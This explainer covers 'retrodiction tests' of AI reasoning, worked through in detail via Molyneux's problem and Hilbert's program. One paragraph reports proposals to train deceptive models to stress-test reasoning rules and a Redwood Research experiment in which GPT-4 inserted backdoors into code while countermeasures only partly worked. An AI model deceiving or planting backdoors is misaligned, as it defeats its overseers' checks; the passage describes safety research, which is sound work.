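# Testing AI on philosophical questions that evidence or proof later settled

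## What the test is and why it was proposed

A retrodiction test checks how well an AI system reasons about a question that the available evidence doesn't yet settle. The tester gives the system only what people knew before some date and asks it a question that philosophers were debating at the time. Experiment or proof has since settled that question, so the tester can compare the system's answer with the known one. Proponents hope to learn whether AI reasoning deserves trust in areas such as ethics, where there are no known answers to check against. Experiments so far have mostly dealt with physics and general history, and the philosophical version is still largely a proposal.

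*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a language model built from English text published before 1931. A tester could ask it whether anyone can prove that mathematics is free of contradictions by elementary means, using only arguments about finite strings of symbols that even a mathematician suspicious of infinity would accept. In 1930, the German mathematician David Hilbert had a research program that relied on the answer being yes. Kurt Gödel published his incompleteness theorems in 1931 (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Kurt Gödel*). Logicians usually take them to rule out Hilbert's program in its original form, so the tester would mark "no" as the correct answer.

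The model might answer no, on the ground that a system rich enough for arithmetic may be unable to prove its own consistency. It can hardly have copied that reasoning from a logic textbook, because the textbooks of 1930 did not contain it. If it sides with Hilbert instead, it is wrong, but so were leading mathematicians of the time, and the tester would want to try many more questions before thinking less of it.

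### Why an ordinary model will not do

A language model is a large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, the formula processes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time and gives a probability for every token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that did come next. In symbols, it lowers the average of −log p(next token | preceding tokens). The 1930 model has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens.

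A language model picks up facts as a by-product of learning to continue text, because it can't do well at continuing a sentence about what Gödel proved unless its parameters somehow favor the right continuation. *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* (2025) notes that knowledge from training is not always accessible when someone later asks for it. *LMEnt* (2025) reports testing a model every 20,000 training steps and finding that it gained some facts and lost others throughout, in a pattern that the frequency of a fact in the text did not fully explain. A list of what went into training is therefore a poor guide to what a model knows.

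A model's knowledge cutoff is the date at which its training text stops. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives January 2026 for Claude Fable 5 and August 2023 for the older Claude Opus 3. With either cutoff, the training text could include more than ninety years of commentary on Gödel. When such a model answers Hilbert's question correctly, it most likely learned the answer from that text, and it may have worked backward from the answer to produce any argument it offers.

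One simple remedy would be to tell the model to pretend that it is 1930. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, tested a similar instruction on economic facts. They collected 2,226 dated American figures and decisions, including inflation rates, share prices and Federal Reserve moves, and turned each into multiple-choice questions. In some versions every candidate value appeared twice, once with a claim to know the outcome and once with an admission of guessing. OpenAI's GPT-5 got 76% right on the facts that simple tricks could not solve, where chance would give about 27%. Yet when asked to recall the values, it claimed knowledge of only 38%. The researchers then told it to assume an earlier date and answer as it would have on that day. Its claims of prior knowledge fell from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy barely moved, so the instruction had changed how the model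 presented its answers without removing what it had memorized.

The problem is worse for the foundations of mathematics than for share prices. Few texts mention the inflation rate of a given month, whereas every history of modern logic describes how Hilbert's program ended.

A retrodiction test also needs the old evidence to contain some clue to the later answer. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) offers a little encouragement from astronomy. One of its programs used no language model, so it could not have memorized later findings. It searched abstracts written before a 2020 cutoff for pairs that disagreed about the same object, and the study found that these disagreements alone gave some indication of which questions later research would answer. It is harder to say whether the philosophy of 1930 held comparable clues, and the answer will differ from one dispute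 to the next.

### Judgments that nothing checks

The test would be unnecessary if people could check philosophical answers directly. A programmer can run code a model has written, and proof-checking software can check its mathematics line by line, but there is no comparable way to check an answer about what people owe to animals.

Carlsmith argues in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* that AI systems will nonetheless have to answer such questions, sometimes without human help. His main example is manipulation. A system that predicts human reactions far better than any person can will constantly have to decide which ways of talking to people are manipulative, in situations that ordinary ethics never had to cover. Asking the person concerned may not help, because their answer would depend on how the system explains the situation.

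Carlsmith points out that some speculative work can be checked later: nobody can yet grade forecasts about the next decade, but anyone can grade forecasts about the last one. He thinks philosophy, and ethics above all, never gets this kind of feedback, because opinion can converge without being right. A retrodiction test tries to provide some of that feedback by collecting the exceptional cases in which a philosophical dispute was answered from outside philosophy. It can only help with questions that have a correct answer, and Carlsmith leaves open that some ethical questions have no objectively correct one.

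People already disagree publicly about how much judgment to hand over to AI. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. He was responding to an Axios story about a debate over giving superintelligent systems some power to decide. Castro separates the question of whether machines should govern people from the question of whether people should let machines do more of their analysis and decision-making. The second kind of delegation requires no formal change in who governs, but it still involves philosophical questions. For example, if a model helps a hospital decide who gets the last intensive-care bed, its advice reflects an ethical position even if nobody asked for one.

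### Shulman's proposal

Carl Shulman, a researcher known for detailed scenarios of how advanced AI might develop, proposed the plan behind retrodiction tests in a 2024 interview on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organization. He was concerned, among other things, about whether people could trust AI advice. If someone asks ChatGPT how to regulate AI companies and it suggests a rule that suits the company that made it, they have good reason to doubt the answer. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, asked how models could improve on harder questions, such as what time is or what the good is, when they get no feedback on whether their answers are right. Shulman replied that the models' reasoning could first be improved in areas that do provide feedback, then applied to those questions.

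The plan begins with rules of reasoning written in ordinary language. Shulman models this on constitutional AI, an Anthropic method in which written principles, such as one against lying, guide a system's training. His proposed principles for reasoning include basic logic, stating a hypothesis before looking at the data, and asking whether one would judge an argument the same way if it favored the other political side. He makes the large assumption that developers will by then be able to get a model to follow such rules.

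Researchers then run AI systems under different rules on questions whose answers are knowable, and see which rules lead to more correct answers. Shulman's evidence that a rule can make a large difference comes from human science. By his account, perhaps half the findings in prestigious journals hold up when someone repeats the study. Findings from Registered Reports, where a journal agrees to publish a study based on its plan, whatever the results, hold up about as often as they should. But this rule fixed selective reporting of experiments, and philosophers' armchair arguments go wrong in other ways.

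The rule set has to stay small and simple. Shulman's extreme case is a petabyte-long rule book that lists what to do in every situation, which would score perfectly but be useless on the next question. Even a short rule book can include known answers if its writers know how the old disputes ended. For example, "Be wary of any formal system that claims to certify itself" restates Gödel's theorem as general advice. Keeping the rule book short limits how many such answers it can hold, but some can still get in.

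Shulman would also test the rules before relying on them. Researchers would train a model to deceive while obeying every rule. Good rules would make the deception fail but still let an honest model succeed. He mentions an early experiment of this kind by the AI safety group Redwood Research, in which GPT-4 tried to insert backdoors into computer programs and the countermeasures only partly worked.

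The next step is to test the rules on hard historical questions. Shulman's example is "With all of the data from 1900, could you forecast quantum mechanics?" Most questions with checkable answers come with plenty of evidence, but contested questions do not. The quantum mechanics question has a known answer, but the evidence available in 1900 was thin, so it is closer to the contested questions the rules are meant for. The rules would move on to those questions only after passing this test. Shulman expects them to do better there than people's present habits, probably by a wide margin. He also warns that history supplies few independent cases.

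His example comes from physics. The reason to use old philosophical disputes instead is that they seem closer to the questions the plan is ultimately meant to address. For example, whether mathematics can prove its own consistency looks more like those questions than how electrons behave. But this narrows the plan and leaves far fewer questions to test on.

Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, restates the idea as "the Carl plan" and considers it arguably the most promising route to AI that reasons well about philosophy. Developers build several superintelligent systems with different "epistemic constitutions". One might rely heavily on intuitions about particular cases, another on simplicity. Developers then put the unverifiable questions to whichever system does best in areas such as mathematics, physical science and forecasting. This version omits the separate check against hard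 historical cases, which is the part of the plan that most resembles the final task. Bentham's Bulldog also doubts that good method is enough, since a correct view in ethics may depend on starting from the right intuitions.

### The working parts

A retrodiction test begins with an item, which is a settled question with a cutoff date, a wording and a scoring key. In the imaginary run, the cutoff date is the end of 1930, the wording is a sentence or two that a mathematician of that year would have understood, and the key is a rule for what counts as a "no".

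The test puts the question to a model whose knowledge cutoff is earlier than the answer. A question as old as Hilbert's requires a historical model, which is trained from scratch on old text alone.

A tester then has to ask the question and score the reply. The phrasing alone can spoil the test, since asking the 1930 model about "incompleteness" gives away part of the answer. Bilder (2025), in *AI Like It's 1930*, proposed a similar time-limited model to find out whether researchers working with one could recreate later breakthroughs. He would forbid them to include in their prompts any information, term or idea newer than the cutoff.

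The remaining step is to infer that because this way of reasoning scored well on settled disputes, its answer to an open question deserves some weight. The rest of the test exists to support that inference, which no experiment can confirm directly because an open question has no known answer to score against.

### Testing a model and testing a method

A good score can be evidence about a particular model or about a way of reasoning, and the experiments differ.

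If the aim is to certify a model, the result applies only to that one set of parameters. Nobody plans to take ethical advice from a model trained only on text up to 1930. Levine and colleagues compared theirs with a model of identical design trained on the modern web, and the 1930 model did worse on standard tests even after they removed questions that made no sense for its period. The models that people do consult were trained on text that includes the answers to the old disputes. A fair test of one of them could use only questions settled since its training cutoff, and philosophical questions are rarely settled within a year or two.

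Testing a method avoids the problem. Evans, in *Vintage Large Language Models*, distinguishes the raw model from what developers add to it, such as document search, prompts for step-by-step reasoning and further training. To measure how well those additions turn a raw model into a good forecaster, he suggests trying them on a model whose training data ends in 2019 and scoring its forecasts for the next five years. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), which credits many of its ideas to Shulman, proposes using a capable model trained on nothing from the last 3, 30 or even 300 years as a "lab" for finding out which kinds of reasoning hold up over long horizons. It also calls for findings that people can understand. For example, learning that arguments from analogy tend to mislead would be much more useful than finding a 100,000-word prompt that works for reasons nobody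 can follow.

Such an experiment could be simple for the Hilbert question and others like it. The tester asks the same historical model each question twice, once directly and once with an instruction to make the best case against its first answer before settling on a probability. If the instruction improves the scores over enough questions, the tester can attribute the improvement to it and add it to a modern model's prompt right away.

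The comparison could mislead in two ways. First, if later text leaked into the training data, it may not help both sets of answers equally. Longer reasoning can lead the model to recall leaked text that it would not use in a quick reply, which makes the method look better than it is. Second, advice that helps a weak model may do nothing for a strong one. Running the same comparison on historical models of several sizes would show whether the benefit shrinks as models grow. Levine and colleagues said in April 2026 that they were already training a larger historical model.

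## Molyneux's problem: a question settled by experiment

On 7 July 1688 William Molyneux, an Irish scientist and politician, sent a puzzle to the English philosopher John Locke. A man born blind has learned to tell a globe from a cube of about the same size by touch. He then gains his sight and sees both on a table. Could he tell which is which by looking, before he touches either?

Before using Molyneux's problem in a retrodiction test, a tester has to decide whether an experiment has answered it. The problem otherwise looks ideal for such a test, because philosophers argued over it for three centuries and it seems to have a yes-or-no answer. In 2011 a team of researchers published an experiment close to the one Molyneux imagined, and the result was a fairly clear no. It is harder to say whether that result also answers Molyneux's own question.

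The puzzle mattered because its answer would help explain where ideas come from. If the man could name the shapes, then sight and touch must be connected, perhaps by a common idea of a cube or by an inborn link between two separate ideas. If he could not, people presumably have to learn from experience how the things they feel will look.

Locke never answered the letter. Molyneux tried again in March 1693 with a shorter version, which Locke printed in the second edition of his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* in 1694. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Molyneux's Problem* gives both texts, which differ slightly. Matthen and Cohen (2024), in *Molyneux's question about perceptual knowledge*, point out that Molyneux first asked whether the man could "know" which was which, and later only whether he could "distinguish, and tell". A hesitant guess that happened to be right might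 count as telling but not as knowing.

### Locke, Berkeley and Leibniz

Molyneux answered no, because the man knows how a cube feels but has not yet learned that a corner pressing unevenly on his hand will look like a corner to his eye. Locke agreed, but claimed only that the man could not say "with certainty" which shape was which "at first sight".

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Molyneux's Question*, Locke thought that a globe first appears to the eye as a flat circle of varied color, and that people learn through practice to judge it to be a ball of one color. A man who had never seen would have had no such practice. Matthen and Cohen find a further reason for Locke's answer in his theory of ideas. Locke held that people form the general idea of a cube from particular experiences of cubes by leaving out irrelevant details, such as temperature and size. If every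 experience belongs to a single sense, whatever remains belongs to that sense too, so a blind man's idea of a cube is an idea of touch, and he can't use it to work out how a cube looks. Matthen and Cohen doubt the last step, because what remains might include something like number or shape that belongs to both senses.

George Berkeley, an Irish philosopher, also answered no in 1709, but on more radical grounds. He held that what people see and what they feel have nothing in common, so a seen line and a felt line could not be added together to make one longer line. In his view, people use the word "square" for both a seen shape and a felt one only because experience has taught them that the two go together. But he conceded that a seen square is better suited than a seen circle to stand for a felt square, because it has several distinct parts that can correspond to the parts of the felt one.

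The German philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz answered yes because of that sort of correspondence. He accepted that the images of sight and touch differ but thought that the ideas behind them share geometrical content. For example, a cube seen face on has four axes of symmetry and a globe has infinitely many. A blind man who understood this about the shapes he had felt could look for it in the shapes he saw after gaining sight. Leibniz's answer assumed that the man would be told that the two things in front of him were the globe and the cube, and that he would have time to get used to seeing and to reason the matter out.

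Under those conditions, Leibniz hardly contradicts Locke. A man could fail to name the shapes with certainty at first sight and still work them out later with a hint. Leibniz disagrees more sharply with Berkeley, who held that sight and touch share no geometry the man could reason from.

### Cheselden's patient

In 1728 the English surgeon William Cheselden reported on a boy of about 13 who had been blind from birth or very early childhood. The boy had cataracts, which cloud the lens of the eye, and Cheselden had pushed them out of the line of sight. At first the boy could not judge distance and thought everything he saw was touching his eyes, much as things he felt touched his skin. BrainFacts' *Molyneux's Problem* adds that he could not understand how a flat painting could represent solid objects, and that a year later he was much better at identifying things by sight. Berkeley thought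 the case confirmed his theory.

Voltaire, Diderot and several others thought the case was ambiguous. The boy's eyes may still have been recovering from the operation, or he may have needed to handle things first or to know some geometry. The remark that pleased Berkeley was also about distance, whereas Molyneux's main question was about shape. A single patient's failure is weak evidence unless someone has checked that he sees clearly enough to tell shapes apart.

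Nineteenth-century doctors reported more cases without producing agreement. In 1841 a Dr. Franz showed a globe and a cube to a teenage patient, who called them a disc and a "quadrangular figure". The patient had already been seeing for several days, so this apparent success with the outlines was weak evidence of what someone could recognize at first sight. Other writers turned to animals. Adam Smith argued from the behavior of newly hatched chicks and newborn foals that some link between sight and touch must be inborn. John Stuart Mill accepted the point about animals but denied that it applied to people.

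### Five newly sighted patients

A better test needed patients who had been blind from birth, were old enough to follow instructions and could still be cured. They are rare in rich countries, where surgeons treat cataracts in infancy. Project Prakash, a humanitarian and scientific program led by Pawan Sinha of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, finds and treats such children in India. Richard Held, Sinha and colleagues recruited five of its patients for the study they published in 2011.

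Four were boys aged 8, 12, 14 and 17 with dense cataracts in both eyes. The fifth was a 16-year-old girl with clouded corneas. Before treatment, all five could distinguish light from dark, and two could tell where a bright light came from, but none could make out shapes. Surgeons replaced the boys' cataracts with artificial lenses and gave the girl a corneal transplant.

The researchers used 20 pairs of solid shapes from a children's building set, similar to Lego, instead of a globe and a cube. Each shape took up at least 6 degrees of the field of view, and even the participant with the weakest sight could resolve detail of about half a degree, so blurred vision should not have mattered much. In each trial the participant examined one shape and then had to pick it out from a pair that included a different shape. Guessing would give 50% correct answers on average.

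Every participant completed three conditions within two days of surgery on the first eye. When participants felt the first shape and then felt the pair, they chose correctly 98% of the time, so they had understood the task and could tell the shapes apart by hand. When they saw the first shape and then saw the pair, they were right 92% of the time. When they felt the first shape and then had to find it by looking, they were right 58% of the time, or between 11 and 12 times out of 20, and no single participant did significantly better than chance.

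The researchers later retested three of the five participants on touch-to-sight matching, using new shapes so that familiarity with the old ones could not help. The average score rose to about 80%, although nobody had trained the participants in the meantime. Two took the retest five and seven days after the first test, but the third took it about four and a half months after. Later accounts tend to describe the improvement as happening within days, which is accurate only for the first two.

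Held and his colleagues concluded that the answer to Molyneux's question was "likely negative". Spence and Di Stefano (2024), in *Old and new versions of the Molyneux question*, count the study among the most rigorous of recent years but think the question remains open.

### Did the participants see the shapes?

The main reason for doubt comes from the philosopher John Schwenkler (2012). In *On the matching of seen and felt shape by newly sighted subjects*, he accepts that the participants had no chance to learn how felt shapes look, but doubts that they could see the shapes properly. The 92% score was supposed to show that they could, but a person can match two views of the same object from the same angle by color, shadow or rough outline, without seeing it as a solid thing. Rough outlines and shadows help much less in matching the object to something felt by hand.

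Sinha's group had supplied evidence for this worry in 2009, when it showed shaded pictures of cubes and pyramids to three patients who had gained their sight between two weeks and three months earlier. The patients reported several objects in each picture, one for every facet. Since they could not see a cube as one object after weeks of sight, patients who had been able to see for only two days probably could not either.

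Held and colleagues had a partial answer. Learning to see whole solid objects takes months, so if that had been the obstacle, the participants should not have improved within a week. They suggested that the participants had learned to match simpler features that both senses can detect, such as corners, edges and curves. If so, the participants lacked something besides the ability to see solid objects when they took the first test. But this answer works only if they could already see these features clearly on the first day, and the only evidence for that is the same 92% score that Schwenkler thinks a cruder strategy could explain.

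Schwenkler proposed several ways to fix the experiment. Researchers could check whether patients still recognize an object by sight when they see it from a new angle. They could put the objects on a rotating platform, since motion seems to help newly sighted people a great deal. In *Do things look the way they feel?*, Schwenkler cites a patient known as MM, who described a line drawing of a cube as a square with lines but immediately saw a cube when the drawing appeared to move. Researchers could also go back to simpler shapes, such as Molyneux's globe and cube, or a flat square and circle. The philosopher James Van Cleve suggested an even simpler test, which asks whether a person who had felt one raised dot and a pair of dots could tell by looking which was which.

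Simplifying the shapes creates a different problem, because simpler shapes are easier to match by inference. Clarke (2016), in *Investigating what felt shapes look like*, argues that a newly sighted person might pass such a test this way. Someone who has felt a square, and now sees four disconnected features in one place and a smooth curve in another, can guess that the four features go with the square. This takes some cleverness but no experience of shape shared by sight and touch. With Van Cleve's dots, the person only has to count to two. Two years after his operation, MM said he was still guessing at what he saw, only better. Clarke suggests looking for signs of real perception, which is usually faster than reasoning and does not depend on what the person believes.

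Clarke treats inference as a flaw in the experiment, but Leibniz answered yes because he thought the patient could use inference. A patient who identified the cube by reasoning from four visible corners would therefore count as a failure on Clarke's reading of the question and a success on Leibniz's.

The 2011 experiment already gave participants part of Leibniz's hint, because they knew that one of the two shapes in front of them was the one they had just felt. They still did little better than guessing. This is only weak evidence against Leibniz, because the participants had to tell apart two fairly complicated block shapes after feeling only one of them, while the man Leibniz imagined knew how both shapes felt and had to tell one with corners from one without.

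Both sides also have to account for the damage blindness does. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed that cats and monkeys deprived of sight in their first months process visual information abnormally for the rest of their lives. Human patients recover more than that finding would suggest, but clearing the eye does not give them an ordinary visual system. Molyneux simply supposed that the man could see. The Stanford Encyclopedia remarks that an experiment matching his description might need a scientific miracle.

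### Later patients, newborns and chicks

Evidence from other patients fits the idea that people can match touch to sight soon after surgery, though perhaps not at once. Maimon, Netzer and colleagues (2023), in *Testing geometry and 3D perception in children following vision restoring cataract-removal surgery*, tested two boys in Ethiopia who had been born with cataracts in both eyes. Four or five days after surgery, each felt a wooden block in a bag and picked out the matching shape by sight in 9 trials out of 10. By then they had had several days to look at things while handling them, so the result cannot show whether they could have done this at first sight. A third boy, born with a cataract in only one eye, got 6 out of 10. He had presumably been matching sight to touch with his good eye for years, so his score shows that ten trials are too few to support firm conclusions.

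Some connections between the senses need early experience. Badde, Sourav and colleagues, in *A Sensitive Period for Automaticity Rather than Ability*, found that people normally link a touch on the body to a place in visual space automatically, and that this depends on having been able to see early in life. But Adriano, Sablé-Meyer and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity to Geometric Shape Regularity Emerges Independently of Vision*, report that people become sensitive to regular shapes such as squares without ever having seen one. Leibniz's answer requires the blind man to have some geometry to reason with. This finding suggests he would, though it leaves open whether he could apply it to what he first saw.

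Newborn babies seem to offer a cleaner test, since their visual systems have not spent years without input. In 1979 Andrew Meltzoff and Richard Borton reported that babies looked longer at the shape of a pacifier they had just had in their mouths. The Stanford Encyclopedia treats this and later newborn studies as suggesting that the answer is yes. Spence and Di Stefano are less convinced because other researchers have had trouble repeating some of the early findings. Even babies a few days old have had some time to look and touch.

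Chicks avoid that last problem, because they can hatch and spend their first day in complete darkness without harm. In *First-sight recognition of touched objects shows that chicks can solve Molyneux's problem*, Versace, Freeland and Emmerson (2024) hatched chicks in dark boxes containing either smooth wooden cubes or cubes with metal bolts sticking out of the sides. Chicks become attached to whatever they grow up with, so a chick that could connect sight with touch should approach the kind of cube it had touched. After at least 24 hours, the researchers put each chick in a lit arena with one cube of each kind behind a mesh, so it could see the cubes but not touch them.

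Of 103 chicks, 72 went near one of the cubes. Those raised with smooth cubes spent 61% of their choosing time near the smooth one, compared with 45% for those raised with bumpy cubes (p = 0.004). The two groups already differed in the first minute. The effect is real but modest, and most of it came from the chicks raised with smooth cubes. The other group's 55% preference for bumpy cubes could be due to chance.

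The study makes it hard to maintain that all animals must learn to connect sight with touch. But its title overstates the result. Both objects were cubes, so the chicks had to tell smooth from bumpy rather than one overall shape from another. They only had to approach an object, not identify it. And chicks can walk and feed themselves within hours of hatching, while human babies take far longer to develop, so Mill's reply to Adam Smith still has some force.

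### Molyneux's question as a test item

The right scoring key for a test item on Molyneux's problem depends on which version of the question the model gets.

| Version of the question | Best answer today | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Complicated solid shapes, at first sight | No | Held and colleagues' participants averaged 58%, where guessing gives 50% |
| Solid shapes, after some days of ordinary seeing and touching | Mostly yes | About 80% in the retests; 90% for two boys in Maimon and colleagues' study |
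| A globe and a cube, after time to see but without touching anything seen | Unknown | No clean test; ordinary learning to see involves touch |
| A globe and a cube, with Leibniz's hint and time to reason | Unknown, plausibly yes | No direct test; Clarke explains how inference could succeed |
| Smooth and bumpy cubes, for a newly hatched chick | Yes | Versace and colleagues' 61% against 45% |

A tester who gives a model Molyneux's 1693 wording and marks "no" as correct is scoring it on the successor question in the first row, meaning the narrower question that the experiment answered. A model that replied "yes, if you tell him which two shapes they are and let him think" would be marked wrong, even though no experiment has shown that answer to be false.

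The cutoff date matters just as much. A model with a cutoff of 1700 could have been trained on Locke's *Essay*, which poses the question and, in the same passage, gives Molyneux's answer of "no" and Locke's agreement. It could not have been trained on Leibniz's reply. According to Bennett's *Leibniz's New Essays*, Leibniz finished the book containing that reply at about the time Locke died, in 1704, and it was published only about half a century after Leibniz's own death. A "no" from this model would show little more than that it had learned Locke's answer.

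A cutoff of 1900 is much more interesting, because the model would have evidence on both sides and no agreed verdict to copy. It could have read Berkeley and Leibniz, Cheselden's and Franz's reports, Smith on chicks, and Mill's answer to Smith. It might notice that patients did badly at first and better later, and that nobody had checked how well they could see. The 1930 model that Levine and colleagues built could take nearly the same test. That model might also know of a case from 1903, in which a 30-year-old man told a ball from a brick a day after he first recognized a face.

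A careful tester would stop the training text before 2007. Held and colleagues published in 2011, but they began testing in January 2007, and Versace and colleagues cite a 2008 abstract by members of the same team as an example of patients failing to transfer from touch to sight. A cutoff of 2010 could therefore let evidence of the result into the training text. Even text from before 2007 could cover MM and the pacifier study, which would make the task easier than it would be for a model whose training text stopped in 1900.

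A bare "no" is weak evidence that a model reasons well, whatever the cutoff. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model that reasons well would say "no" 90% of the time, and a model that just repeats the most famous answer would say it 80% of the time. A "no" then multiplies the odds that the model reasons well by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, which would raise a tester's confidence from 50% to about 53%.

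A more detailed prediction could be much stronger evidence that the model is reasoning. Suppose it predicts that newly sighted patients will match shapes well within each sense, do little better than chance at recognizing by sight a shape they have only touched, and improve sharply within a week. If a good reasoner would predict this 30% of the time and a repeater 3% of the time, the odds that the model is reasoning rise tenfold, and a tester who started at 50% moves to 91%. A repeater could still copy some of this pattern, because Mill argued in 1842 that people learn to see depth but learn it quickly.

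The tester can ask for such a prediction in words that a reader in 1900 would have understood: "A child blind from birth gains sight through surgery. Two days later the child handles a wooden figure without seeing it, then looks at two figures, one of which has the same shape. In 20 such trials, how often will the child choose correctly?" The tester would also ask about matching by sight alone and about a child who has been seeing for a week, preferably each in a fresh conversation so that one question gives no hint about another. The answer key is a set of percentages, so the tester can give partial credit for near misses, but should not demand great precision because the percentages come from five people, and only three for the retest. Scoring the model's reasons as well would reveal more but is harder to do fairly.

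A drawback of this version is that a model could correctly forecast the result of a psychology experiment without having any view about whether sight and touch share an idea of shape, which was the part philosophers cared about.

### How far the question is settled

Molyneux's question as he asked it is not settled, if a settled question is one on which experiment has produced broad expert agreement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, revised in January 2026, the 2011 study suggests the answer is no if Locke's "at first sight" is part of the question, but it is still open whether the answer would be no if the man had time to learn to see without touching anything. Matthen and Cohen think there are many Molyneux questions, most of which only experiments can answer.

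The narrow result is better established. Newly sighted patients who can match block shapes by touch alone and by sight alone mostly fail to match them from touch to sight in the first two days, and at least some of them can do it a week later. Few critics dispute this finding, though they do dispute its explanation. It rests on very few patients, however, and a larger study that used moving objects or simpler shapes could still change the answer. A retrodiction test could therefore include one item about what patients do at first sight, but not yet one about whether Locke or Leibniz was right.

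## Hilbert's program: a question settled by proof

A theorem of Gödel's undermined Hilbert's hope for an elementary proof that mathematics is free of contradictions. Critics of the experiment on newly sighted patients could ask whether it tested what Molyneux had in mind. A theorem leaves less room for that kind of doubt because it holds for anything that meets its conditions. A tester can also ask a model for a proof as well as a "no", and use a computer to check it.

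### The trouble with infinity

Hilbert came to the problem of consistency through geometry. Mathematicians can show that the axioms of geometry are consistent if analysis, the theory of the real numbers, is consistent. They treat each point as a pair of real numbers, so any contradiction in geometry would also appear in analysis. In 1900 Hilbert listed finding a direct proof that analysis is consistent as the second of his 23 open problems.

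Paradoxes made the problem more urgent. Bertrand Russell considered the set of all sets that are not members of themselves, which is a member of itself exactly when it is not. Gottlob Frege's system of arithmetic allowed such a set, and the favored account of the real numbers relied on similar assumptions. A single contradiction makes a whole system useless, because in ordinary logic every statement follows from it, including 0 = 1.

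The Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer had a more basic objection. He rejected reasoning about an infinite collection as if someone had already gone through all of it. Mathematicians often reason this way, and much of ordinary mathematics depends on it. They assume, for example, that either some whole number has a given property or none does, even when nobody can find such a number or show that there isn't one. In 1921 Hermann Weyl, a former student of Hilbert's, took Brouwer's side in a paper about a "new foundational crisis". Hilbert replied that summer in three talks in Hamburg.

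### What Hilbert proposed

According to the logician Richard Zach in *Hilbert's Program Then and Now* (2005), Hilbert's plan was to write all of classical mathematics as a formal system and then prove that system consistent by "finitary" means.

A formal system consists of axioms and rules of inference that are explicit enough for a machine to apply. A proof in the system is a finite list of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier formulas by a rule. The system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. It is complete if, for every statement in its language, it proves the statement or its negation. Hilbert mainly needed consistency, but he also expected arithmetic to be complete and in 1928 asked for a proof of that too.

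Hilbert never defined finitary reasoning exactly, but it deals with concrete signs and never treats an infinite collection as complete. His examples begin with numerals written as rows of strokes, such as 11 and 111. Joining 11 to 111 visibly gives the same row as joining 111 to 11. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hilbert's Program*, Hilbert accepted the statement that there is a prime between p + 1 and p! + 1, for a particular number p, because it only abbreviates a finite list of possibilities. He accepted "1 + n = n + 1" as a claim about any numeral someone might produce, but not as a claim about an infinite totality of numbers.

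Hilbert could still seek a proof of consistency under this restriction. A theory may be about infinite sets, but its proofs are finite strings of signs. Saying that the theory is consistent means that any string someone produces will not be a proof of 0 = 1. If Hilbert could prove this by finitary reasoning, he would have justified the methods Brouwer rejected, using only arguments that Brouwer had no reason to dispute.

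For example, the logic of "not" and "if … then" can be proved consistent using only finite tables. The proof assigns each basic sentence the value true or false and uses a table to work out the values of longer sentences. Every axiom is true whatever the starting values, and the rule of inference never leads from true sentences to a false one, so every provable sentence is always true. The sentence "it is not the case that if A then A" is always false, so it has no proof and the system is consistent.

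Arithmetic is harder because no finite table covers a statement about all numbers. Hilbert's strategy, the main example in Zach's *Hilbert's Program and Infinity* (2026), was to remove such statements from proofs. He replaced each phrase like "there is a number such that" with a term standing for a particular number, then looked for actual numbers that would turn the proof into a list of simple calculations. If this always worked, no proof could end in 0 = 1, because no correct calculation does.

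Weyl complained that a consistency proof would not show that mathematics was true, and that Hilbert was left with "the bloodless ghost of analysis". Hilbert later answered by comparing mathematics to physics. Physicists can theorize about electrons without seeing them, as long as the theory gives correct results where they can check it. In the same way, he thought, mathematicians could use infinite sets freely if doing so never led to a false statement about particular numbers. The program's philosophical defense of the infinite therefore depended on a mathematical result.

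By 1928 Hilbert's program seemed close to success. His collaborator Wilhelm Ackermann had published a consistency proof for a system of analysis in 1924, but it was flawed. John von Neumann had given a correct proof for a weaker system, and Ackermann had then revised his method. Hilbert told a congress in Bologna that the two men had established the consistency of number theory, and that proving the consistency of analysis required only one more elementary theorem. A well-informed reader in early 1930 had good reason to expect the program to succeed.

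### Gödel's two theorems

Gödel's first incompleteness theorem is that any consistent formal system in which one can do a certain amount of arithmetic is incomplete, meaning that its language contains a statement the system can neither prove nor disprove. His second is that no such system can prove its own consistency.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* explains that the first theorem needs only seven simple axioms about zero, counting, addition and multiplication. The usual proofs of the second need somewhat more, including a limited form of mathematical induction, the rule that a property holds of every number if it holds of 0 and always passes from one number to the next. Arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, for example, is too weak for either theorem to apply, and in 1929 Mojżesz Presburger showed that it is complete.

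Gödel's *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Principia Mathematica and Related Systems* (1931) used a version of the system in *Principia Mathematica*, the three-volume work in which Russell and Alfred North Whitehead derived mathematics from logic. Gödel noted that his argument also covered the standard axioms of set theory. A fully general version came only in 1936, after Alonzo Church and Alan Turing had made the idea of a mechanical procedure precise.

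Gödel coded formulas as numbers. He first gave every sign a number: 0 has the number 1, the sign f for "the next number after" has 3, and "not" has 5. To code a string of signs, he raised 2 to the number of the first sign, 3 to the number of the second, and so on through the primes, then multiplied the results. The string "f0", the system's name for 1, has the code 2³ × 3¹ = 24. Since every number breaks down into primes in only one way, anyone can recover the string from its code. A proof is a list of formulas, so Gödel could code it in the same way.

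Once formulas and lists of formulas are coded as numbers, whether a list proves a formula is a question about two numbers. Gödel needed 45 definitions to express "x is the code of a proof of the formula with code y" in ordinary arithmetic. Anyone can check this relation for particular numbers by calculation, and the formal system can do the same calculation, proving that the relation holds when it does and that it fails when it doesn't.

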